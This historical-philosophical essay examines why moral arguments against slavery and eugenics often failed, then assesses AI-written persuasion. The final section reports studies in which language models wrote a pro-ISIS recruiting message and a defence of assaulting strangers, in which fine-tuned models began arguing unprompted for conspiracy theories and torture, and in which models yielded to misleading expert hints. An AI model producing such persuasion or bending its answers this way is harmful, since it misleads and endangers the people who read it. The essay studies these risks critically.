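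Former slaves had the best evidence against slavery, but they were also the easiest witnesses to disbelieve. Northern audiences began to doubt that a speaker as good as Frederick Douglass had ever been a slave, so in his 1845 autobiography he named his masters and the places where he had lived. A. C. C. Thompson, a white man who had been a neighbour of those masters, wrote to a Delaware newspaper to expose him, saying that he had known the author as Frederick Bailey, an unlearned and ordinary slave who could not have written the book. Douglass thanked him for confirming that he had been a slave where he said. By Thompson's reasoning, no one could give credible first-hand evidence of slavery, because writing well proved that a man had not been a slave.

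The historian Christopher Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that none of the leading British abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. He also says that almost everyone on the European side, including opponents of slavery, believed in racial inferiority in some form.

That shared belief weakened their replies. Nicolas de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher, argued that slavery violated universal rights, yet he wanted to free the slaves over several decades. Agnes Tam writes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that he imagined people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that their former masters, whom he regarded as robbers and murderers, could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. Elizabeth Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History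 with Elizabeth Anderson* that Condorcet also objected to the treatment of women because it violated their rights, but demanded equal rights for them immediately.

Condorcet said that the slaves weren't ready for freedom. A defender could justify his gradual approach by the power of the owners instead, since slaveholders would never have agreed to anything faster. Anderson mentions that most Latin American countries chose gradual emancipation partly for that reason. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, also thought the slaves weren't ready, and wrote in 1807 that they were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom (quoted in the Acton Institute's *Heroes and monsters*). Once an abolitionist grants this, he and the slaveholder disagree only about the date of emancipation, and the slaveholder can argue for delay indefinitely.

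Defenders of slavery could also change their arguments. For centuries Europeans had said that slaves were prisoners from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. By the middle of the eighteenth century, Brown says, people had come to regard this as a convenient fiction, though Smith was still using it in 1849. Defenders in Britain then avoided morality and talked about trade, while the Americans turned to race, Leviticus and the European poorhouse. A critic who had spent years documenting how slave traders provoked wars in Africa now had to answer claims about skulls. Finding a new reason is no fault in itself, and abolitionists found new ones too. It looks like rationalisation when someone loses his main reason and is just as confident as before, which is what Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first question was designed to detect.

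Slaveholders who accepted the case against slavery still stood to lose a great deal of money by acting on it. Historians usually put the market value of American slaves in 1860 at $3 billion or more, which exceeded the money invested in the country's railways and factories combined. Slaves were worth roughly $800 each on average, so an owner who freed thirty people gave up $24,000, or some eighty years' wages for an unskilled labourer earning about a dollar a day.

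Money alone does not explain why people defended slavery. Frederick Ross, the minister whom Lincoln imagined eating bread that his slave had earned, said he had freed slaves worth $40,000, yet he still defended slavery. In November 1861 Lincoln drafted a plan to pay Delaware $400 for each of its 1,798 slaves in return for emancipation, but his supporters there dropped it when they saw that the legislature would reject it. Slaves were less than 2 per cent of Delaware's population, so few voters had much property at stake. Many voters were more afraid of what free Black people might ask for next.

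### Anderson on the failure of argument

If good replies met this much resistance, it is natural to ask whether they did anything at all. Anderson thinks that argument on its own did very little. Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. People with unaccountable power over others tend to confuse what they want with what is right.
2. Moral principles such as the golden rule did not correct this bias, because slaveholders accepted the principles and disputed how they applied.
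3. Two things did correct it: contention, meaning organised resistance that stops life from going on as usual, and practical trials of emancipation.
4. So moral progress depends more on resistance and experience than on reflection by the powerful.

The debates over Scripture support her second premise, since ministers had a ready answer to the golden rule. She also thinks that asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves was ineffective. If she is right, Lincoln's argument about A and B, which he kept private, would probably not have persuaded them.

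Contention includes slaves breaking tools or leaving the plantation without a pass, and British campaigners giving up sugar. Anderson regards it as evidence as well as pressure. She thinks moral rules must be ones everybody could accept, so a person who runs away shows that he does not accept the rules of slavery. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the Civil War, and Tam reports Anderson's view that their service undermined the claim that they were unfit for freedom.

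Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) discusses how observers disagreed about what experiments in emancipation had shown. Many freed people in the Caribbean stopped working long hours on sugar and grew their own food. According to Tam's summary of Anderson, white abolitionists took this for laziness, although they had preached that a free man should be his own boss.

This example shows a difficulty in Anderson's position. If white observers could see a successful experiment as a failure, then experience needs interpreting as much as Leviticus does. Southerners constantly cited Haiti as proof that emancipation meant massacre. Anderson reasonably answers that the freed people have to take part in the interpreting, but to do that they have to argue.

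A common objection is that she generalises from one country, since her best-known paper on the failure of argument concerns American slavery, and slavery ended differently elsewhere. This is partly unfair, because she has also written about the Caribbean and Britain. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes one of her lectures, which opens with John Newton, a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no scruples about his work until abolitionists began to challenge the trade.

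But Britain fits her account only in part. Tam argues that the campaign that ended the British slave trade in 1807 was not resistance by the oppressed. Nearly all the people who signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were a small minority among the campaigners. Tam also thinks most Britons already knew slavery was wrong, so the movement did not need to correct their moral views. Even Newton may have changed his mind before the movement started.

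Anderson's account better explains the abolition of slavery itself. At Christmas 1831 as many as 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt. The colonial authorities put down the revolt and hanged more than 300 enslaved people. Less than two years later, Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Britons had been petitioning for abolition since the 1820s, so the revolt wasn't the only cause, but it made delay look dangerous.

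Her general conclusion that only the victims' own resistance can produce moral progress also seems too strong, because it would leave no hope for people who cannot resist. Small children cannot organise resistance, yet Parliament took them out of the mines in 1842. Patients in German asylums could do very little for themselves, and the protest that embarrassed Hitler came from von Galen.

### William Henry Brisbane

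Argument could sometimes persuade slaveholders. William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist from the Beaufort District of South Carolina, owned more than thirty people. In 1835 he was editing a religious newspaper, where he attacked Christians who opposed slavery. That year he read Wayland's case against slavery and tried to refute it. According to Furman University's *William Henry Brisbane*, he failed, and the more he studied the Bible, the less he could reconcile it with slavery.

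Baptists and the American Civil War's *May 17, 1863* says that he freed his slaves gradually and that his family and friends scorned him. The authorities arrested him twice, a mob threatened him, and he left for Cincinnati. There he gave a speech about his change of mind, which abolitionist newspapers spread widely. It survives as *A former slaveholder explains how he became an abolitionist, 1840*.

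Brisbane's case shows that argument could move a slaveholder. It probably mattered that he was trying to write a rebuttal, which made him check each step, and that he felt bound by the Bible whatever it turned out to say. But these conditions were not enough for everyone. Bledsoe studied Wayland just as closely two decades later and came away with a list of fallacies. William Turpin, an earlier South Carolina slaveholder, seems to have turned against slavery without the help of a book. In a letter quoted by Christianity Today, he wrote that he had lived in a slave state for more than half a century, knew how masters treated slaves, and was so convinced of slavery's evil that he had freed about fifty people. His case fits Anderson's emphasis on experience better than Brisbane's does.

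Brisbane's conversion also changed little around him. Since 1820 South Carolina had allowed owners to free slaves only with the legislature's permission, so even a planter who agreed with him could not simply free his own. Brisbane returned during the Civil War, after the Union navy had taken the coast, and oversaw auctions of plantations. By 1863 the white families who had fled inland were calling him "the most hated man in Beaufort."

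### Honour, alternatives and averted eyes

Other writers agree with Anderson that good arguments were available long before slavery ended, but they disagree about what was missing.

Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Honor Code* (2010) that people give up a bad practice when it begins to seem dishonourable. Chinese parents knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel, and the practice had been illegal, but it lasted about a thousand years. It then collapsed within a generation or so, after reformers persuaded educated families that it made China ridiculous to foreigners. Appiah thinks working people in Britain came to see slavery as an insult to everyone who worked with their hands.

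Tam uses this idea to explain why people go along with practices they privately condemn. A person wears black to a funeral because others expect it, whatever he thinks of the custom. Britons had similarly taken for granted that the country's greatness depended on its commerce, including the slave trade. In Tam's account, the abolitionists won by persuading them that greatness required something else.

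A reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that ridicule could have worked against slavery as it did against foot-binding. Honour helps to explain why Britons acted when they did, but it also made Southerners more determined to defend slavery. Calhoun called the abolitionists' petitions "insulting," and Southern politicians treated every criticism of slavery as an attack on the South's good name.

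Nigel Pleasants, a British philosopher, thinks that moral argument could not be enough while people were unable to imagine doing without slavery, which nearly every society had treated as an unavoidable part of life for thousands of years. In his view, people remained complicit because practical obstacles kept them from seeing slavery as dispensable, not because they didn't know it was wrong. Wage labour eventually supplied a workable alternative. The North American colonies offer some support for this view, because several began to restrict slave imports before the Revolution, when their slave populations were already growing without new captives.

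It is less clear that the availability of wage labour explains the timing. England had relied on wage labour at home for centuries before anyone campaigned against the slave trade. Wage labour also held little appeal for the owners. The slave trade was still so profitable in 1807 that the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's decision to abolish it "econocide," according to The New York Review of Books. Pleasants's argument better explains why people who wanted sugar and cotton, but did not much care who grew them, were able to listen to the case against slavery.

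Michele Moody-Adams, an American philosopher, puts more of the blame on the people themselves. She argues that they showed what she calls affected ignorance, choosing not to know what they could easily find out. A Southern legislator who made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and then said that slaves had no gift for learning, was keeping himself ignorant in this way. The campaigners in Britain seem to have understood the problem. They printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold, and Brown says the campaign tried to make visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about. Moody-Adams's account has the advantage of excusing no one, but it does not explain why, after generations of looking away, so many people stopped in the late 1780s.

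Brown's own answer is that the American Revolution made slavery something people could use against their political opponents. For a long time, everyone in the empire except the slaves had benefited from saying nothing about it. In the 1770s the colonists blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, though neither side did much about it. Quakers, evangelicals and ambitious young men like Thomas Clarkson then took up the cause, each partly for reasons of their own. Brown thinks people rarely act on their principles, and compares slavery to eating meat, which many people think is cruel but still do.

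He goes too far when he says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. Haiti's slaves had freed themselves by 1804, three years before Britain abolished even its slave trade. But he is right on his main point, that the arguments against slavery had been available for decades before a quarrel about something else gave people a reason to use them.

The political scientist Neta Crawford gives argument itself a larger role. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (Crawford, 2002), she points out that people have to justify what they do because forcing everyone to cooperate takes too many resources. She also lists the ways an opponent can attack a practical argument. For example, an opponent of the claim that Britain needed the slave trade to train sailors for the navy could say that trained sailors aren't worth so many African lives, that the trade doesn't really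 train them, that other voyages would train them better, or that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Clarkson disputed the factual claim that the slave trade trained sailors. He went through the muster rolls of slave ships and found that their crews died at a far higher rate than crews in other trades, about one man in five on some estimates, so the trade was killing sailors more than training them. This argument required no sympathy for Africans, which may be why it was useful in Parliament.

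Crawford's chapter on slavery, *Decolonizing bodies*, opens with a quotation from Elizabeth Heyrick, an English Quaker whose 1824 pamphlet urged people to stop buying West Indian sugar. Heyrick complained that too much time had been lost in argument and that the cause needed something "more efficient than words." She was right that boycotts put pressure on planters in a way that pamphlets did not, but she still needed a pamphlet to persuade people to boycott.

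These accounts are easier to reconcile once it is clear who had to be persuaded. Anderson is right that almost no argument worked on slaveholders, but slavery in the United States did not end because they changed their minds. Lincoln won the election of November 1860 with about 40 per cent of the vote and hardly any support in the South, after promising only to stop slavery from spreading, and seven states seceded before he took office in March 1861. Two generations of sermons, fugitives' memoirs and petitions had influenced Northern voters, who owned no slaves and had less to lose by listening. Calhoun foresaw this in 1837, when he warned that abolition had already taken possession of the pulpit and the schools and that the next generation in the North would grow up hating the South.

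### Cases chosen in hindsight

The table lists only cases in which a practice lasted long enough to do enormous harm. Nobody keeps a list of cruel proposals that a good reply stopped at once, so the record may make refutations look weaker than they are. Fitzhugh's idea of some kind of slavery for Northern workers got nowhere. In July 1931 the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against letting a member introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation. It is hard to say how much that vote was due to the critics' arguments and how much to the existing loyalties of Catholic and Labour MPs. But a study that included Britain as well as Virginia would give a less gloomy picture of what critics can do.

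It was also harder then than it is now to tell which side was using sophistry, partly because defenders accused their critics of it too, as Bledsoe accused Wayland, and were sometimes right. When Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor answered with a parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, in which he joked that her reasoning would give rights to animals as well. Taylor was testing her argument by what else it would prove, but her conclusion was true. The test misled him because he was sure that animals could have no rights, and many people now think they have some.

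Slowness to accept a refutation can also be a good thing. Hoche thought he had refuted the old rule that doctors must preserve life, and Trotsky thought he had refuted Kautsky's objections to terror. Both made points that their opponents could not easily answer right away. A reader in 1920 who could not say exactly what was wrong with Hoche's argument, but still refused to accept that asylum patients should die, was reasoning better than one who was persuaded.

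## What the history suggests about moral arguments written by AI

Hoche had to write to asylums for figures before he could argue about the cost of their patients, and Fitzhugh spent years on his books. A language model, a program that learns to write from a very large body of text, can produce a defence of almost any position in seconds. Researchers have tested how well such arguments persuade, whether readers check them, and whether the models will write defences of terrible conclusions. These experiments don't show whether AI could lead people to accept something like slavery for the long term. Researchers could hardly test this, because they would have to try to persuade participants that such a practice was acceptable.

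### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell the participant which. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

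The table shows how much each group of people changed participants' agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI moved its participants.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
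| Competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to various groups of human persuaders.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The researchers think the AI's advantage came mainly from the number of checkable claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 when they slowed it down. Slowing it also made the conversation less enjoyable, so the number of claims may not fully explain the advantage.

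The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Janney had also faced a large number of claims in Smith's speech.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

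These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

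So a single conversation with an AI is unlikely to convert anyone permanently to a monstrous view. But a Charleston congregation heard the case for slavery in sermons and read it in newspapers for thirty years, and nobody yet knows what effect years of conversations with a persuasive AI would have.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

The policy experiments also don't show whether people weigh moral reasons or simply follow a recommendation. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, in favour of either the generous or the selfish choice.

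In the first study, 189 participants leaned towards whichever choice the advice favoured. The effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate, though participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. Half received sensible answers and half received nonsense, such as a suggestion that daily interpretive dance would help with a lazy project team. When the chatbot then advised them on a dilemma, its advice moved both groups about equally.

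The third study had 663 participants, and this time the chatbot always recommended the selfish choice. One group read only the recommendation and a restatement of the facts, and moved about 7 points toward that choice on a 100-point scale. A second group read plausible reasons, which worked no better. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated, and moved about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and treat it with caution. They conclude that people accept moral advice if it seems good enough and reject it when they notice an obvious fault.

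Moral sophistry would pass such a check, because its faults are hard to see. Holmes's comparison of sterilisation with vaccination, for example, contains nothing as obviously absurd as a sentient laptop. This is an inference from the results of Landes and colleagues, who did not test plausible reasons with subtle errors. A participant might also check more carefully if the advice were to kill someone rather than to disappoint an uncle.

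This finding seems to conflict with the policy experiments, where more claims meant more persuasion. A likely explanation is that those participants were learning new facts, whereas everyone who read about the laptop already knew all the relevant ones. Calhoun's use of the census resembled the policy conversations, since few of his readers could have known the figures.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such influence lasts. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, and one from total consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

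Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules than the other group did, by 0.90 standard deviations. Two weeks later the difference was 0.53. They also gave less weight to consequences, by 0.98 standard deviations at first and 0.73 two weeks later. These are large differences for an experiment of this kind. But participants saw the same dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers, and 34 of the 160 people who started did not finish.

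In a second study, 274 Americans also rated eleven policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. Lyu and colleagues found that the rule-based chatbot lowered support for nearly all of them by making people more attached to rules. The other chatbot had no such effect. The policies included compulsory organ donation and wider methods of interrogating terrorists, but also abortion rights and mandatory vaccination. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of rules would rather leave things alone than take part in a change that might be wrong.

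Caution about new policies would have counted against Virginia's sterilisation law in 1924, but it would have favoured slavery in 1832, when emancipation was the new policy.

### Whether models will argue for terrible conclusions

Persuasive ability would matter less if models refused to use it for evil ends. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, drew up 600 statements that ranged from harmless facts to incitement to violence. They instructed each model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, who began by rejecting the statement, and a third judged whether each reply tried to persuade. Many models often tried, even when the statement was plainly harmful, though some refused.

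Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, generated a message in favour of joining the terrorist group ISIS. It begins with the supposition that peaceful methods are blocked or too weak, followed by the question of which means an essential end would justify. It describes the harm as "a painful but unavoidable consequence" of fighting a larger harm. The argument is close to Trotsky's defence of the Red Terror, and likewise includes no evidence that peaceful methods have failed or that killing would work better.

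Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, produced a defence of hitting strangers with a wrench, on the grounds that the shock might wake people from complacency. The same reasoning would excuse any crime that was shocking enough.

These messages are crude and seem unlikely to lead many people to act. The test used simulated users, so it measures what a model will attempt, not whether anyone would believe the result. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and most developers have since released others. Even so, the ISIS message shows that a model can reproduce the structure of a historical justification without being given the reasons.

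A chatbot might also start arguing for such things when nobody has asked it to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, repeated the test without the instruction to persuade, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before any extra training, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 23 per cent of cases and for clearly harmful acts in none. The researchers then trained it on about a thousand arguments on harmless subjects, with the deceptive ones removed. After that, it argued for conspiracy theories in 59 per cent of cases and for clearly harmful acts in 4 per cent. In one reply, the model suggested that kidnapping and torture might be needed "to protect others from even greater harm."

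Four per cent is low, and larger models may behave differently. By comparison, training the model on deliberately malicious replies raised the figure for harmful acts to 82 per cent. But the result with harmless arguments is still a reason for caution, because a company that trains a chatbot to sell shoes would not expect it to recommend conspiracy theories.

### Cheaper arguments and cheaper replies

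More proslavery arguments would probably have made little difference to American slavery. Tise found that the case for slavery hardly changed between 1701 and 1865, and anyone who wanted a reason to own slaves could find one at church or in a newspaper or pamphlet.

Easily generated arguments may matter more to someone who already holds a conclusion and wants a justification for it. Dana, who wanted to keep the $20 bill, had to think of her own excuses. She could now ask a chatbot for ten, and ask again if they seemed weak. An official who wanted to close a home for disabled people could do the same. The experiments cannot detect this effect because they assign arguments to people at random, whereas someone who is rationalising looks for arguments until he finds one he likes.

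A chatbot can also point out what is wrong with an excuse, and some people will ask it to. Brisbane, the South Carolina Baptist, set out to refute Wayland and ended up agreeing with him. But he had to find Wayland's book and work through the argument himself, and most slaveholders never tried.

AI clearly makes some refutations faster. Jarvis and McCune Smith had to search the census returns by hand for towns that reported insane Black people but no Black residents. A computer could find all such towns in a second, even without AI. Other refutations depended on knowledge that was not in the documents. Jarvis knew that the patients at Worcester were white. Lombardo had to think to look for Carrie Buck's school reports, and to talk to her. A model can compare the records it has, but it can't recover what happened in a foster home if nobody wrote it down.

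There is some evidence that quick replies work on false factual beliefs. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The same technique can correct false beliefs or spread them, and a reader who hears only one side has little protection.

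One way to make sure that readers meet both sides of an argument is to have two AI systems debate it before a human judge, as Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. They hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But in 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found that short debates written by people did not help judges with similar questions, so the benefit seems to depend on how the debate is run.

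In Khan's experiment, each question had a correct answer in the story, and the judges could rely on the debaters' quotations because the system checked them. Judges of moral arguments often lack these advantages. Fuller and Wayland both quoted the Bible accurately and still disagreed about slavery.

Debate would help most with factual premises. A model arguing against Calhoun could have quoted one of the census entries that listed more insane Black people than Black residents, and most judges would have seen the problem. Debate would have helped less with Jennings's claim that sterilisation was worth it if it prevented even one case, because a judge who gave no weight to the harm of sterilisation would have found nothing to correct.

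It is also unclear whether an AI system could serve as the judge. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one. On factual questions, the models changed a wrong answer to the right one 40 per cent of the time when the hint was correct, and a right answer to the wrong one 32 per cent of the time when it was misleading. On moral questions, they followed correct and misleading hints about equally often (36.8 and 37.1 per cent). Such a model would have been a poor judge of sterilisation in 1927, when experts and the Supreme Court supported it.

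A weakness of this result is that the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A model that can't tell which answer the benchmark counts as right will follow hints in both directions equally often. But even when the models were confident of a right answer, misleading hints changed 41 per cent of the moral answers and 19 per cent of the factual ones, so guessing may not be the whole explanation. Also, none of the nine models was among the strongest from 2026.

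### Reach and fit

In 1835 a mob could stop abolitionist papers by burning mailbags. A government can still block websites, but anyone who can reach a chatbot can ask for arguments against a local custom without the neighbours knowing. Such privacy might have helped a Southerner in Brisbane's position, who risked arrest and his family's scorn. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week.

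Private arguments are also harder to answer, so a bad one can persuade people without being challenged. Smith gave his speech in a courthouse, so Janney could reply in the newspaper within ten days, and readers could compare the two. If Smith had made his case in a thousand separate conversations, with different verses and examples in each, Janney would not have known what to refute.

A chatbot can also tailor its argument to one person's beliefs. Proslavery writers had to choose premises that a whole audience shared, such as the authority of the Bible. Stringfellow's biblical defense of slavery might not persuade an unbeliever, and Nott's theory of separate creations might offend a Baptist. A model could use skull measurements to persuade the unbeliever and Leviticus to persuade the Baptist, and neither would see that the two arguments conflicted.

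In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), the philosopher McKenna describes an experiment that supports the worry. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either each other or GPT-4. The model was about as persuasive as a person when it had no information about its opponent, and significantly more persuasive when it had details such as age, education and political affiliation.

The same ability could improve replies. Clarkson won over members of Parliament who did not care about Africans by showing that the slave trade killed British sailors. Wayland's arguments from the New Testament changed the mind of Brisbane, a Southern Baptist to whom Condorcet's appeals to universal rights would have meant little. A model could help a critic find a premise that a particular reader already accepts. But the critic might concede too much, as Wilberforce did when he agreed that slaves were not ready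 for freedom.

### Whose testimony the models have

Language models learn from writing that people preserved, so the exclusion of victims' testimony carries over into the training text. Southern laws against teaching slaves to read kept most of them from leaving any account of their own. Many more planters' letters and ministers' sermons survive. But modern models have also learned from Douglass and two centuries of criticism, which is probably why most chatbots readily explain what was wrong with slavery.

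A model trained only on old text would lack those corrections. In late 2025 a group that included economists at the University of Zurich described a family of models called Ranke-4B, some of which were trained on nothing written after 1913. The group warned that the models reproduce the racism and antisemitism of their sources. Such a model would presumably repeat much of what eugenicists then believed about heredity, since Punnett had yet to publish his calculation and Lombardo's findings were seventy years away. But its training text would also include Wayland, Janney and Firmin. One could use it to investigate whether a period's errors can be found from its own writing alone or only with later evidence.

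Today's models may have a similar blind spot about people who are poorly represented in writing. Nobody can confidently identify them, for the same reason that few white Virginians in 1830 could have said whose testimony they were missing.

Models could also make it easier to dismiss true testimony, as Thompson tried to dismiss Douglass's autobiography. Today a hostile official could say that an AI wrote a prisoner's letter, and many readers would find that plausible. The prisoner could name people and places, as Douglass did, but this would help only if somebody was willing to check them.

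Anderson's point that resistance is evidence as well as pressure suggests a further limit on moral arguments written by AI. A model can describe a grievance clearly, but it risks nothing by doing so, and an essay it writes on behalf of enslaved people would not show that any of them had refused to work.

### Who controls the supply

McKenna doubts that AI will become vastly more persuasive than people, because people are usually wary of attempts to influence them. AI was more persuasive than every group of people Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which partly contradicts this, but the decline to 1.9 points supports his view that lasting persuasion is hard.

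McKenna worries more about how many arguments AI can produce and who owns the models. He imagines public debate as a "marketplace of arguments" that ought to offer a fair sample of the good arguments on each side. People are slow to write and publish arguments, which limits how much of the market any one side can fill. McKenna compares AI models to sophists for hire, who will argue for any side without believing it, and points out that only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Those companies could flood the market or tilt it, which would be a problem even if they meant well, because they might be wrong about which conclusions are true.

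History gives this some support. Rosenberg inferred that planters influenced the Southern press, and Kendall let postmasters decide which mail Southerners could read. A company that decides which positions its model will defend has similar power over its users. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the company would have this power even if everyone had equal access to the model.

Strict rules about accuracy would not remove the problem, because someone has to decide what is accurate. In 1844 Calhoun's department was responsible for the census, and he insisted that its figures were sound. A chatbot required to follow official statistics at the time would have told people that freedom made Black Northerners insane. McKenna makes the related point that people who disagree about a vaccine will also disagree about whether an AI campaign for it is honest.

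But having only a few AI companies can also make refusals more effective. If every leading model declined to write recruiting material for terrorists, anyone who wanted it would have to write it themselves or use a weaker model. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will sell what the others refuse to provide. This helps only if the companies refuse the right things. In 1850, a monopoly that refused to defend slavery would have done some good, but one based in Charleston would more probably have refused to criticise it.

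The market may also be less concentrated than McKenna suggests. Chang and colleagues started from a model that anyone can download, and each of their training runs took at most about four hours on a single processor. Their model is far weaker than the ones that beat the debaters. But the slowed-down AI, with about a dozen claims per conversation, did as well as coached debaters, so a persuader may not need the most advanced system to match a skilled person. Small campaign groups could benefit, as could people no company would knowingly serve.
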